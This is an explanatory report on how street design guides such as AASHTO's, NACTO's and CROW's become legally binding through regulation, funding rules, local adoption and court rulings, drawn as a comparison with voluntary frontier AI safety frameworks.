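# Street design guides as a model for frontier AI safety standards: how voluntary guidance becomes binding

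## What are street design guides and frontier AI safety standards, and what makes them voluntary?

A street design guide is a manual in which a professional or public body recommends how to build streets, including how wide to make a lane, where to put a kerb and how to get a cyclist across a junction. It has no legal force of its own. The best-known guides for cycling come from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) and the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) in the United States, and from CROW in the Netherlands. Some of their recommendations have become binding, meaning that a road authority faces a legal consequence, such as a fine, an order or a refusal of funding, if it builds something else. This happens when regulators cite a guide in a regulation, funding agencies make it a condition of their money, cities adopt it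 as their own rule, or courts use it to judge whether a road authority took enough care.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies, government institutes and standards bodies have published safety standards for these models, which developers first adopted by choice. The question is whether those standards are becoming binding by the same routes as the street guides: citation in regulation, funding and adoption, and the courts. The analogy may fail because a bike lane can stay in place for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months.

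### Who writes and approves the guides

AASHTO is a nonprofit association of the highway and transport departments of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The heads of those departments form its board, and volunteers from their staffs do the technical work in committees. The people who approve an AASHTO guide therefore come largely from the agencies that will use it.

The current bicycle guide, which AASHTO published in December 2024, shows how this works. It began as a research project that the national cooperative highway research programme funded and directed, according to the *Project Summary* by Toole Design, the consulting firm that was the guide's lead author. Two AASHTO committees, one on design and one on non-motorised transport, were responsible for the text. AASHTO (2019) explains in its manual for authors and editors that a committee or task force votes on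 most publications before production starts, and that members of the responsible committee answer for the document's technical accuracy. Toole Design's *The new AASHTO Bike Guide is here* reports that agency representatives in every state and territory supported the guide. The firm is promoting its own work there, but one would expect broad agreement from a process that gives every state a say. Such a process also takes time, and the fifth edition came out twelve years after the fourth.

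NACTO's members are city transport agencies, so the state departments that vote on AASHTO's guides don't vote on NACTO's. NACTO published its first bikeway guide in 2011. It describes its guides as written "by and for cities" and says hundreds of cities rely on them. The third edition, NACTO's *Urban Bikeway Design Guide* (2025), draws on other design guidance, city case studies, research, evaluations of existing streets and what NACTO calls "professional consensus".

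CROW is a Dutch non-profit organisation for governments and businesses. Its name was once an acronym for a centre for regulation and research in civil and traffic engineering. Two Dutch lawyers, Oskam and Overes (2015), describe how it works in *De juridische status en het gebruik van CROW-richtlijnen bij wegbeheerdersaansprakelijkheidszaken*, an article on the legal status of CROW's guidelines. Its supervisory board includes delegates of the construction industry, the national road agency, the provinces, the municipalities and the water boards (which manage some Dutch roads). CROW agrees the content of each publication with these sector bodies, which then commit themselves to it. More than 400 road authorities use its method for road maintenance.

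CROW develops its guidelines in working groups. John Boender of CROW explains in an undated article, *De rek in richtlijnen* ("The stretch in guidelines"), that the organization brings together the parties with an interest in a problem. These can include road authorities at every level of government, the cyclists' union, freight carriers, public transport companies and the motoring association ANWB. Engineering firms write the text. Boender concedes that this leads to a lot of argument, but he values the result because the people who must apply it support it.

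### What a bikeway guide contains

The 2024 AASHTO guide runs to about 630 pages and covers the choice between types of bikeway, their dimensions, junctions, traffic signals, bridges, signposting, snow clearance and bicycle parking. Much of this is advice on how to choose between options. For example, if the best street for a bike lane has no room for one, the designer may look for a quieter parallel route. In their webinar on the guide, *2024 AASHTO Bike Guide*, Chrzan and Colman (2025) say research indicates that the detour should add less than 30 per cent to the trip.

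Dimensions mostly come as ranges. In the preface to AASHTO's *Guide for the Development of Bicycle Facilities* (2024), the committee responsible explains that most design elements have a range of values that may be acceptable depending on context, and it warns practitioners not to "let the perfect be the enemy of the good". The guide distinguishes a minimum, a recommended and a maximum range. Chrzan and Colman illustrate each with a street:

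- For the minimum range, they show a 5-foot (1.5 m) bike lane directly beside parked cars. Designers should use such values as little as possible, because they are likely to reduce mobility, safety and comfort.
- For the recommended range, they show a 6-foot (1.8 m) lane with a 4-foot (1.2 m) buffer beside the same parked cars. AASHTO took the values in this range from research or established good practice.
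- For the maximum range, they show a 6-foot lane with two 3-foot (0.9 m) buffers. Designers should consider this only where cyclists are numerous and all road users clearly benefit.

In these examples, the strip of street set aside for cycling grows from 5 feet to 10 and then to 12. A city that builds the 5-foot version and a city that builds the 10-foot version can both claim to have followed AASHTO. If someone later turned the guide into a rule that merely required compliance with it, cities could still choose either width.

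NACTO also sets different levels for its dimensions, but it treats the lowest more strictly. These minimum values are for streets with little room, and NACTO warns that lanes built to them will typically be uncomfortable over long distances. Where even the minimum will not fit, NACTO advises choosing another type of bikeway.

CROW's cycling manual ties the width of a cycle path to the number of people who use it. Hulshof (2018) reproduced the figures from the 2016 edition in slides for a Dutch cycling congress. A one-way path separate from the road should be 2.00 m wide for up to 150 cyclists in the peak hour, 2.50 to 3.00 m for 150 to 750, and 3.50 to 4.00 m for more than 750. Hulshof then asked whether this knowledge was still up to date.

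In spring 2022 CROW-Fietsberaad, CROW's centre for cycling, raised the minimum path width from 2.00 to 2.30 m, the width two people need to ride side by side safely and comfortably. The old figures were based on studies from the 1980s and 1990s, before cargo bikes and electric bikes became common. Newer research also suggested that widening the narrowest paths would improve safety the most. On one-way paths, 10 per cent more width was associated with 13 per cent fewer collisions.

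Over 40 per cent of cycle paths in Dutch urban areas were too narrow under the old recommendations, and almost 60 per cent are too narrow under the revised ones. CROW-Fietsberaad acknowledged that road authorities could not deal with every path at once and gave them a calculation tool for setting priorities, but it could not order anyone to widen a path. The figures show that a respected guide does not ensure compliance, even in a country with as much cycling as the Netherlands.

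### Guides, standards, regulations and the word "shall"

People in the field use the word "standard" loosely. Toole Design calls the AASHTO guide "a new national standard", and NACTO recommends that cities and states adopt its guide "as a standard", which implies that the guide is not a standard until they adopt it. The terms need separating because much of the argument about voluntary rules depends on which kind of document people mean.

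A design guide explains options, gives reasons for its recommendations, and leaves the decision to the designer. A standard states requirements against which someone can check a product, process or design, and it may be voluntary or legally required. For example, the international standard ISO 23599 covers the textured strips that help blind pedestrians find their way. As Chrzan and Colman summarise it, a strip that lies across a pedestrian's path must be at least 2 feet (0.6 m) wide, or people will not detect it. An inspector can check the width with a tape measure, but whether the builder had to comply depends on a law or a contract. A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes under powers from a legislature, and those it covers must obey it whether or not they helped write it.

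Boender sorts the Dutch documents in a similar way, but also calls the norms of NEN, the Dutch standards institute, "hard" once NEN has adopted them. Boender places CROW's guidelines below both these norms and legislation such as the Dutch traffic code, which road designers must follow. This ranking describes engineering practice better than it describes the law, because most NEN norms are legally voluntary until a statute or contract requires them.

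The fourth kind of document, which is binding although much of it is advice, causes the most confusion. The American example is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes and which governs signs, signals and road markings. The flyer for AASHTO's *Guide for the Development of Bicycle Facilities* describes the MUTCD as the approved national standard for any street, highway or bikeway open to public travel. In the MUTCD, "shall" marks a requirement, "shall not" a prohibition, and "may" an option. "Should" marks a recommendation, from which an engineer may depart based on professional judgement or a study of the site.

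NACTO's guide is not binding by itself, but it uses "must", "should" and "may" to distinguish between its statements. Most of its recommendations are "should" statements, for features that are nearly always desirable but do not fit everywhere. "May" covers optional features. NACTO rarely uses "must", reserving it for cases where a regulatory standard applies or existing practice needs correcting. In the first case, the obligation comes from the regulation and would exist without the guide. In the second, "must" only shows how strongly NACTO recommends the change. CROW's publications also mix legal requirements with recommendations. Boender points out that some passages restate existing law and that designers may not depart from those, whatever the publication is called.

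Whether a sentence is binding depends on both the legal status of the document and the verb. The MUTCD is a binding document, but a "should" in it is only advice. A "must" in NACTO's guide is worded as an order but may have no legal force. AASHTO's manual for authors and editors has a section called "Words to Use with Care", and its first entry is "may", "will", "shall" and "should".

A single bike lane can fall under both kinds of document. The MUTCD governs its painted symbols and signs, which are traffic control devices. Designers turn to guides such as AASHTO's or NACTO's for the lane's width and the kerb that separates it from traffic, because the MUTCD does not regulate geometry. AASHTO's general manual on road geometry, which engineers call the Green Book, looks much like its bicycle guide, but a federal regulation cites the Green Book as a design standard.

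A guide without legal force still constrains designers. Boender holds that road authorities may depart from a CROW guideline if they give reasons showing that their own solution is at least as safe. Many do depart. In a survey of people at a Dutch traffic conference in 2005, most municipal road authorities said that they intended to follow the guidelines, but they named road markings, speed humps and roundabouts among the things they built differently. They explained that the guideline did not fit the site, politicians had decided otherwise, or there was no money. Boender estimates that about 70 per cent of road authorities follow CROW's contested advice to give cyclists priority over cars at roundabouts in built-up areas. The other 30 per cent give drivers priority, and Boender regrets the inconsistency but does not suggest that they have broken any law.

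### Voluntary standards for frontier AI

Lawmakers usually define frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 frontier AI law uses 10^26. A voluntary safety standard for such models sets out how developers should assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. No law requires developers to follow it. The developers themselves issue the most specific standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published what is now called a frontier safety framework, which describes the tests the company will run on its models and the precautions it will take if a model proves dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, publishes shared guidance. Broader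 documents that cover many kinds of AI systems come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

These documents vary as much as the street documents do. ISO and IEC's standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. The American risk framework is closer to a design guide. A company's own framework has no exact counterpart among AASHTO, NACTO and CROW, because the company that writes it also has to follow it and can rewrite it. The closest street equivalent is a city's own design manual. In a company's framework, "will" is a statement about the company's own conduct, and whether anyone else can enforce it depends on law outside the document. California, for example, now requires the largest frontier developers to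 publish a safety framework and follow it.

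## How does a regulation turn a design guide into law?

An agency can make a guide binding by citing it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The guide then has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it in full in the rule. US federal agencies may do this if the people affected can reasonably obtain the document and the Director of the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette of rules, approves the citation.

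AASHTO's road geometry manual, the Green Book, has gone through this process several times, but its bicycle guide has not.

### How the Green Book enters federal regulation

The process starts inside AASHTO. Its Technical Committee on Geometric Design develops and updates the Green Book, according to Kroboth, who represents the American Public Works Association there. The state highway departments then vote on the text. Federal officials take part in AASHTO's work but do not vote.

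FHWA next publishes a proposal to cite the new edition and invites comments. Three state departments, four industry organisations and four individuals commented on the proposal to adopt the 2011 edition (Federal Register, 2015). In response, FHWA corrected a publisher's address and added a sentence supporting the use of other guides, but it left the Green Book as AASHTO had written it. FHWA explained in its rule on the 2018 edition that it relies on AASHTO because AASHTO's committees vet new research and its ballots ensure that a majority of state departments support each publication (Federal Register, 2022).

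The final rule adds the citation to section 625.4 of title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations (23 CFR 625.4). The cited edition then governs new construction and reconstruction on the National Highway System (the Interstates and other major roads). The current text, eCFR's *Design Standards for Highways*, applies the standards on that system regardless of who pays for the work. Federally funded projects on other roads follow state standards.

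The system also includes city streets. NACTO pointed out in its 2015 comments that a recent statute had added many city-owned arterial streets. NACTO and two advocacy groups, Smart Growth America and PeopleForBikes, asked FHWA to list NACTO's *Urban Street Design Guide* in the regulation too, either as guidance or as a standard for urban streets. The advocacy groups also wanted the bikeway guide listed. FHWA refused, replying that the regulation lists standards, meaning documents with "specific criteria and controls", and that guides supplementing those standards did not need to be listed.

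FHWA's distinction is less clear than it sounds. In the same notice it described the Green Book as a manual to assist agencies, containing "design guidelines" and a range of acceptable values. NACTO's guides also contain specific dimensions. The Green Book is a standard on these roads mainly because FHWA has cited it, and a reader could not work out its legal status from the text alone. (A later statute lets some cities use other guides on certain projects, if their state agrees.)

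### How long the process takes

AASHTO published the sixth edition of the Green Book in 2011 and the seventh in 2018. FHWA took about four years to adopt the sixth and more than three to adopt the seventh.

| Step | 2011 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| FHWA proposes to cite it | 2 June 2015 | 24 November 2020 |
| FHWA publishes the final rule | 13 October 2015 | 3 January 2022 |
| The rule takes effect | 12 November 2015 | 2 February 2022 |
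| New designs must follow it | 12 November 2015 | 2 February 2023 |

Public consultation accounts for only part of the delay. In 2015 FHWA went from proposal to final rule in just over four months, but it had waited about four years before proposing the rule. For the 2018 edition, it waited about two years before proposing a rule and then took 13 months to finish it.

FHWA also gave the states a year to prepare for the 2018 edition. In the 2015 round, Pennsylvania had asked for time to prepare because it expected to need three years to redraw its standard designs for sign and signal supports. FHWA refused, saying that states were already using the newer documents. By 2022 it allowed a year for all the updated standards, with extensions in unusual circumstances.

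In August 2026 the regulation still cited the 2018 edition. Some of its other citations have become more outdated. Until 2018, for example, it cited AASHTO's 1995 specifications for testing road materials. FHWA's *Design Standards for Highways* (2018) replaced them with the 2017 edition. The 2022 rule then removed the specifications because FHWA had decided they should not be mandatory in all circumstances.

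The slow cycle also preserves mistakes. In 2018 FHWA adopted interim revisions to the bridge welding code, although they had not been available when it drafted its proposal. They remained a federal design standard for about three years. FHWA removed them in the 2022 rule, explaining that AASHTO had issued them only to alert bridge owners and fabricators to proposed changes.

For road geometry, delay in adopting a new edition often does little harm. FHWA described the basic criteria in the 2011 Green Book as essentially unchanged. The 2018 edition changed more, adding categories for rural towns, suburbs and urban cores to the earlier division between urban and rural roads. Designers could use these ideas before 2022, but the edition that was binding until then did not include them.

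A similar delay would matter more for frontier AI. A rule that took effect in late 2026 and cited a four-year-old standard would rely on a text written in 2022, before any developer had published a frontier safety framework.

### Why the regulation cites one edition

Members of the public have twice suggested ways to end the delay. In 2015 one proposed leaving the edition out of the regulation so that FHWA could adopt new Green Books by memo. In 2018 another proposed citing "the most current version at the time of contract advertisement". FHWA replied to both that the federal rules on incorporation by reference, in 1 CFR part 51, require a precise citation that includes the title, date and edition. Those rules also limit approval to the edition cited and exclude later amendments.

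If a regulation could adopt all future editions automatically, it would stay up to date without FHWA repeating the rulemaking every few years. However, AASHTO's members would then change federal law whenever they approved a new edition, and FHWA would have no chance to refuse it. State departments would still vote in AASHTO, but the public, including cities, cyclists and manufacturers, would have no proposal to comment on and would lose its formal chance to object.

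Automatic updating also raises a constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers take part in setting binding wages and hours for their competitors. Critics argue that automatic updating similarly gives a private body lawmaking power. The objection is weaker for AASHTO than for a trade association, because AASHTO's voting members are state governments. But those governments must also follow the Green Book, so automatic updating would let them loosen their own obligations. California's frontier AI law comes close to this arrangement, because it binds developers to their own safety frameworks.

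Since 2022, FHWA has been able to grant a "programmatic exception", which allows many projects to use a newer edition of a cited standard before the regulation is updated. FHWA's headquarters must first find that this is in the public interest. *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards* (Burrows, 2026), issued in March 2026 by the director of FHWA's bridge office, approved twelve newer editions and revisions of bridge, sign-support and welding standards. One was the 2024 edition of AASHTO's bridge design specifications, although the regulation still cites the 2017 edition. States may use the newer documents, but the cited ones remain the legal requirement.

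This exception applies only to newer editions. Minnesota had asked for a broader process to let a state depart from the Green Book across all its projects, with FHWA's approval. FHWA declined because it wanted to keep relying on the criteria the states had agreed on through AASHTO.

### How designers can depart from the Green Book

Some sites cannot accommodate the standard design, such as where a historic building stands in the way of the road's shoulder. The regulation therefore allows design exceptions, which are documented and approved departures from the standard on a single project. The person deciding must consider the safety and service gained for the money, how the design fits the adjoining stretches of road, and how soon the road is likely to be rebuilt. FHWA makes the decision or leaves it to a state that has agreed to take on the task. The regulation also permits exceptions for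 experimental features.

Exceptions apply to what the regulation calls "specific minimum values". Much of the Green Book consists of ranges and explanations, and a designer who chooses a value within a range needs no exception. Since 1985, FHWA has required formal exceptions only for what it designates "controlling criteria", those with the most effect on safety and traffic operations.

FHWA's *Implementation of New Design Criteria for Projects on the National Highway System* (1993) listed the thirteen criteria then in force, including design speed, lane width, shoulder width, gradient, stopping sight distance and the load a bridge can carry. Departures from anything else in the Green Book needed less formality. Everett (2015), then director of FHWA's office of programme administration, told the agency's field offices that states should document such departures under their own laws and directives.

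On 5 May 2016 FHWA cut the list to ten, dropping bridge width, vertical alignment and sideways clearance to obstacles. It also limited the full list to roads with a design speed of at least 50 miles per hour (80 km/h). On slower roads, only design speed and structural capacity still apply.

The change matters for cycling because cities often make room for a bike lane by narrowing car lanes. On a main street with a design speed of 30 miles per hour, a car lane narrower than the Green Book's minimum no longer requires a formal federal exception. The whole book is still part of the regulation, but on such a street FHWA's formal approval process covers only two items in it.

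A member of the public complained in 2018 that exceptions undermined the regulations. FHWA answered that exceptions had existed for decades and were essential for fitting a road to its surroundings. Both can be right, because a standard would be unworkable on some sites without exceptions but would bind very little if they were easy to get. Much depends on who approves them. Where a state has taken over approvals from FHWA, a state agency approves exceptions to a standard that state agencies also voted on.

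FHWA has also reduced the need for exceptions on existing roads. Under the 2022 rule, a state can write its own criteria for resurfacing and repairing freeways and submit them for approval. Work that meets the approved criteria needs no exception. Previously, such work had to meet the standards for new freeways unless the state obtained an exception. FHWA cited research that had improved engineers' understanding of how road geometry affects crashes, and argued that states could spend limited money better by looking at how each road performed.

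### A manual that the government writes itself

The MUTCD, the manual on signs, signals and markings, has the same legal status, but FHWA both publishes it and makes the rule that gives it force, with no private body involved. FHWA still uses incorporation by reference, in 23 CFR part 655, and must cite a particular edition. The manual applies much more widely than the Green Book because it also covers roads off the National Highway System, even private roads open to public travel.

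The manual changes slowly, even though a federal agency writes it. FHWA published one edition in 2009 and the next, the eleventh, in December 2023. Even small corrections need a rule. NIST's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), an entry in its database of standards cited in federal regulations, records a revision that made technical and editorial corrections to the eleventh edition and took effect on 5 March 2026.

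States must also adopt each edition, and they had until 18 January 2026 to adopt the eleventh. Draft minutes from the NCUTCD (2026), the national committee that advises on the manual, show that shortly before the deadline its members expected twenty states to adopt the federal text unchanged, ten to write their own version and the rest to add a state supplement. State versions can vary in detail but must substantially conform to the federal one.

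A city that wants to try a road marking the manual does not allow must first send FHWA a request to experiment. The request describes the problem, the proposed device, where the city will use it, and how the city will measure the results. The city also promises to remove the device if it proves dangerous, restore the site when the trial ends, and report its findings.

If trials or other research produce good results, FHWA can issue an interim approval, which lets road authorities use a device before FHWA completes the rulemaking that would add it to the manual. They apply for permission, accept FHWA's conditions and keep a list of where they have installed the device. FHWA announces these approvals on its MUTCD website, along with its official interpretations of the manual.

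Green paint in bike lanes was approved this way. After trials in several cities, FHWA gave interim approval in April 2011, so cities could legally use the colour for more than twelve years before the manual's eleventh edition included it in December 2023. This process lets cities try new designs legally without letting each city decide for itself whether its experiment worked. It also produces evidence for the next edition, because cities that get permission to experiment must evaluate the results and report them.

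### Guidelines that need another agency to adopt them

A federal agency can also write non-binding guidelines. The US Access Board's Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines (PROWAG) cover disabled people's access to sidewalks, crossings, kerb ramps, pedestrian signals and on-street parking. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 lets the board set minimum guidelines, but leaves enforceable standards to the Departments of Justice and Transportation. FHWA's *US Access Board Publication of the Final Public Right of Way Accessibility*, a notice issued before either department had acted, explains that the departments' standards must be "consistent with" the guidelines, but that the guidelines are not enforceable under the Act until the departments adopt standards.

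The U.S. Access Board took almost 24 years to complete the first step. Its chronology, *About the ADA and ABA Accessibility Guidelines for the Public Right-of-Way*, begins with an advisory committee in October 1999. The board released drafts in 2002 and 2005, proposed a rule in 2011, and published the final guidelines on 8 August 2023.

Two agencies have since adopted them, each for the facilities under its authority:

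- The General Services Administration, which manages federal property, adopted them on 3 July 2024. U.S. Access Board's *GSA Adopts Access Board’s Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines into Enforceable Standards* (2024) explains that this was under a different law, the Architectural Barriers Act. That law covers federal facilities and some that others build or lease with federal money. The housing and defence departments and the Postal Service have their own standards, as FacilitiesNet's *GSA Adopts Access Board's Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines* notes.
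- The Department of Transportation adopted them on 18 December 2024, with effect from 17 January 2025, but only for new and altered transit stops. Its rule, U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation for Individuals With Disabilities; Adoption of Accessibility Standards for Pedestrian Facilities* (2024), explains that its independent authority under the Act extends only to public transport facilities. Ordinary sidewalks and crosswalks belong to the Department of Justice.

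The transport department adopted the text without modification, and none of the 88 comments opposed adoption in general. The department also asked whether to go further and restrict stops where passengers get on and off the bus in a bike lane. Forty-four organisations and individuals opposed a restriction, many arguing that such stops had caused few problems or that cities needed flexibility on narrow streets. Fifteen supported one, including ten disability groups, who feared that blind passengers would collide with cyclists they could not detect. The department shared the concern but did not restrict these stops while research continued.

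The rule took effect on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the new president, Donald Trump, told departments to consider postponing rules that were not yet in force. That was too late to postpone this rule, but the department paused its enforcement until 20 March (Federal Register, 2025).

The Department of Justice went further in September 2025 and withdrew 54 planned regulatory actions. *Department of Justice; Withdrawal of Rulemaking Actions* (2025) attributes the decision to the government's deregulatory initiative and to changing needs and priorities. Vu and Egan (2025), two lawyers, report that one of the 54 concerned accessible routes in public areas under state and local control, and they expect no such rule from this administration. In February 2026, seven members of Congress wrote to ask about progress and noted that the department had still not adopted PROWAG (Office of Rep. Hayes,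 2026).

A guideline can thus go through long consultation, win broad support, and still not be binding on most of the streets it describes. Pacific ADA Center's *Administration halts two pending ADA regulations* (2025) stresses that the Act still requires cities to make public services accessible, including sidewalks and kerb ramps. Cities lack a detailed federal standard for meeting that duty, though they may consult PROWAG. Streetsblog USA's *PROWAG Passed. Now What?* (2025) lists rules that remain unenforceable outside transit projects, such as those on accessible detours around roadworks and audible signals at crossings.

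The same article gives one example of what adoption can change. Pierce Transit, a bus operator in Washington State, created a post for an accessibility coordinator partly to understand its obligations under PROWAG. One operator is not much evidence, but Pierce Transit would have had no such obligations if PROWAG had been only advisory.

### Who owns a standard that has become law?

Anyone can read the MUTCD for free, because federal publications have no copyright in the United States. FHWA has also kept patented devices out of the manual. In December 2017 it withdrew an interim approval for a flashing beacon at pedestrian crossings after learning that the design was patented. It approved the beacon again in March 2018, after the patent holder gave up its claims.

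AASHTO owns the copyright to the Green Book and sells copies, and the federal citation does not oblige it to give them away. AASHTO's (2025) catalogue lists a multi-user licence for one bridge specification at $12,498 and offers a 20 per cent discount to anyone who buys two or more publications.

Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal texts online, objected when FHWA proposed to cite the 2011 Green Book, arguing that the public could not reasonably obtain the cited documents. FHWA replied that people could inspect them at its department's headquarters in Washington, and that the state and local agencies concerned were already using them. This answer addresses the needs of the agencies that build roads, but it does little to help a cyclist far from Washington check whether a road meets the standard.

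The non-profit had a greater effect in court. It had posted hundreds of standards that federal or state rules cited, and three standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement: ASTM (materials and testing), the National Fire Protection Association, and ASHRAE (heating and ventilation). In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC ruled that the non-profit's free, non-commercial posting of the cited standards was fair use, an exception to copyright.

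American courts weigh four factors in such cases, and the judges found that three strongly favoured Public.Resource.Org. It was informing people about the law, not competing to produce a better technical standard. The texts had legal force, which weakened their claim to protection. The organisation also had reason to copy whole standards, because the regulations had cited them whole. The fourth factor, harm to the market, was less clear. The standards bodies could not show a definite loss of sales, although the copies had been online for years. The court observed that the bodies regularly update their standards while regulators are slow to update their citations, so professionals may still buy the current edition even when the older one cited in law is free online.

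The court did not decide that a standard loses its copyright when a regulation cites it, and a company that sold copies would have a weaker defence. AASHTO was not a party to the case, but the court's reasoning appears to cover a non-profit that posts the 2018 Green Book. 23 CFR 625 does not cite AASHTO's 2024 bicycle guide, so that regulation would not bring the guide within the court's reasoning.

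In the EU, private bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a product made to that standard meets the law unless someone shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act also relies on this presumption of conformity.

A builder sued the supplier of crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin after the stone swelled and damaged the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for the stone, which an Irish court asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court agreed to do so, holding that the standard was part of EU law even though a private organisation had written it. It reasoned that the Commission had requested and supervised the work, and that the standard's legal effects depended on official publication.

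If harmonised standards are part of the law, it is hard to justify charging citizens to read them. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish non-profit, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Like the American judges, it left open whether the standards were still under copyright.

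The standards bodies argue that sales pay for organising the committees, editing the drafts and keeping the text up to date. If free copies destroyed that income, the bodies would have to ask governments to pay or charge participants more, which could leave the drafting to large companies. Governments would also lose expert work that they now get at little cost.

Their opponents reply that the experts who write standards mostly volunteer or are paid by their own employers, and that citing a standard in law itself creates buyers for it. AASHTO's case for charging looks weaker than most, since state employees write and approve much of its guidance and a publicly funded research programme paid for the project behind its bicycle guide. But AASHTO still has staff and publishing costs, which member states would have to cover if sales fell. Some standards bodies have compromised by letting anyone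 read cited standards online but not download or print them. Several of the bodies that sued Public.Resource.Org did this, which made it harder for them to argue that free access would ruin them.

Access to AI standards varies in the same way. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is free, and developers publish their own safety frameworks online. ISO and IEC sell their standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, so a law that cited it would raise the same dispute.

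## How does a guide gain force through funding rules, permission and local adoption?

Most bikeway guides gain force without any national regulation citing them. Instead, a federal agency recognises the guide, a city adopts it, or a government refuses to pay for projects that ignore it. These steps are usually quicker than incorporation by reference, and easier to reverse. In the United States, NACTO's guides have gained force through federal recognition and local adoption. Dutch road authorities adopt CROW's guidelines themselves, and the British government uses grants to enforce its cycling guidance in England.

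### From federal encouragement to a right to choose

In 2013 an American engineer who wanted to build a protected bike lane had little official support, because AASHTO's guides did not include the design. Streetsblog USA's *FHWA to Transportation Engineers* reports that many engineers feared liability if someone crashed on a design that departed from federal guidelines. California and Illinois had rules that stopped cities from building protected lanes in some circumstances. The Green Lane Project, which promoted these lanes, surveyed transport professionals about the obstacles, and more than 90 per cent said it would help if FHWA endorsed NACTO's bikeway guide.

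On 20 August 2013, four FHWA associate administrators told the agency's field offices that FHWA supported using NACTO's guide as well as AASHTO's. In their memorandum, *Bicycle and Pedestrian Facility Design Flexibility* (Shepherd, Waidelich and colleagues, 2013), they still called AASHTO's guides the "primary national resources". They also reassured engineers that the MUTCD, the federal manual on signs, signals and markings, allowed or did not rule out the vast majority of NACTO's designs. Cities could test the others through the manual's experimentation process.

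One example was Missoula, Montana, which asked in January 2010 for permission to try coloured bike lanes. After a year, the city reported that about 70 per cent of motorists had noticed the colour. It also found two problems it had not set out to study. Cyclists felt uncomfortable where the coloured lane ran close to the doors of parked cars, and pedestrians walked in the lane to avoid crowded sidewalks. The trial supported FHWA's decision to approve green paint in 2011.

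The memorandum told engineers they could use NACTO's guide but did not require them to. It also gave cities no power to overrule a state that insisted on its own standards. Congress gave cities some of that power in two later statutes.

The first was the FAST Act of 2015. Section 1404(b) lets a state allow a city to use a different design guide on roads the city owns, including National Highway System roads other than Interstates. FHWA must have recognised the guide, the city must have adopted it, and the city must receive the federal money directly. The last condition rules out most projects. FHWA's *Design Standards and Section 1404 of the FAST Act Questions & Answers* (2016) explains that direct recipients are normally the states and territories, and that a city qualifies only if it wins certain competitive grants, and then only for the project the grant funds.

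FHWA did not write these conditions into its regulation until January 2022, after Congress had passed the second statute, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. Section 11129 of that act added a paragraph to section 109(o) of *Title 23*, the federal highway statute. The new paragraph lets a city use a recognised guide it has adopted, without asking the state, on any road it owns outside the National Highway System. The city must sponsor the project but need not receive the money directly.

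| Condition | 2015 act, section 1404(b) | 2021 act, section 11129 |
|---|---|---|
| Which roads | City-owned roads, except Interstates | City-owned roads off the National Highway System |
| State's permission | Required | Not required |
| City's role in the project | Direct recipient of federal funds | Project sponsor |
| FHWA recognises the guide | Required | Required |
| City adopts the guide | Required | Required |

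Cities therefore have the most freedom on their smaller streets. Large urban arterials carry the most traffic and are often the most dangerous for cyclists. They are also more likely to be on the National Highway System, where the state can still refuse permission.

The statute still generally requires projects off the National Highway System to follow state standards. A city is exempt only if it has adopted a recognised guide and meets the other conditions. NACTO (2021) read the new provision more broadly, telling its members that states passing on federal money may no longer require cities to follow state design standards.

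A city that meets the conditions can have its work judged against the guide it chose instead of the state's. FHWA's *Section 1404 of the FAST Act, Section 11129 of the IIJA* (2024) gives the example of a city that adopts NACTO's *Urban Street Design Guide* for a project on the National Highway System, with its state's agreement. The guide has no legal force of its own, but the city would then need federal approval, in the form of a design exception, only if the project missed one of the guide's values for a controlling criterion.

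### Has FHWA recognised the bikeway guide?

NACTO tells cities that US law "explicitly allows" them to apply its street and bikeway guides to federally funded projects on city streets. FHWA's list of recognised guides does not support that claim for the bikeway guide.

FHWA's list, updated in February 2025, recognises three alternative roadway design guides: NACTO's *Urban Street Design Guide*, the Global Designing Cities Initiative's street guide with its supplement on children, and the Institute of Transportation Engineers' guide to walkable thoroughfares with its handbook. NACTO's bikeway guide is listed separately, among publications that "may be useful references". FHWA explains that these focus on one mode of travel and are not comprehensive roadway guides, though designers can use them alongside a comprehensive guide. FHWA also put AASHTO's 2024 bicycle guide in this group, so it was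 not singling out NACTO.

The disagreement probably comes from a change in FHWA's definition. In 2016 FHWA defined the recognised guides as those listed in its 2013 memorandum or the accompanying questions and answers. The memorandum named the bikeway guide, so NACTO's claim was correct then. The 2021 act refers to guides "recognized by the Federal Highway Administration" without naming any. FHWA's current page supersedes the 2013 memorandum and lists the bikeway guide only as a reference. NACTO still describes the 2025 edition as recognised and refers readers to that page.

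FHWA's list is the better predictor of how a federal official will treat a project, because the statute lets FHWA decide which guides to recognize. If a city adopts only NACTO's bikeway guide, its state could insist on the state manual. The city can reduce that risk by also adopting NACTO's street guide, which meets the legal condition, and using the bikeway guide for the detail on cycling.

NACTO also overstates its street guide's legal status, though by less. It says federal law requires the transport department to "use" the guide when developing standards for the National Highway System. Under the U.S. Code, the department "may develop criteria" for that system and must "consider" the guide if it does. It must also consider a handbook on wildlife crossings and AASHTO's work on the Green Book.

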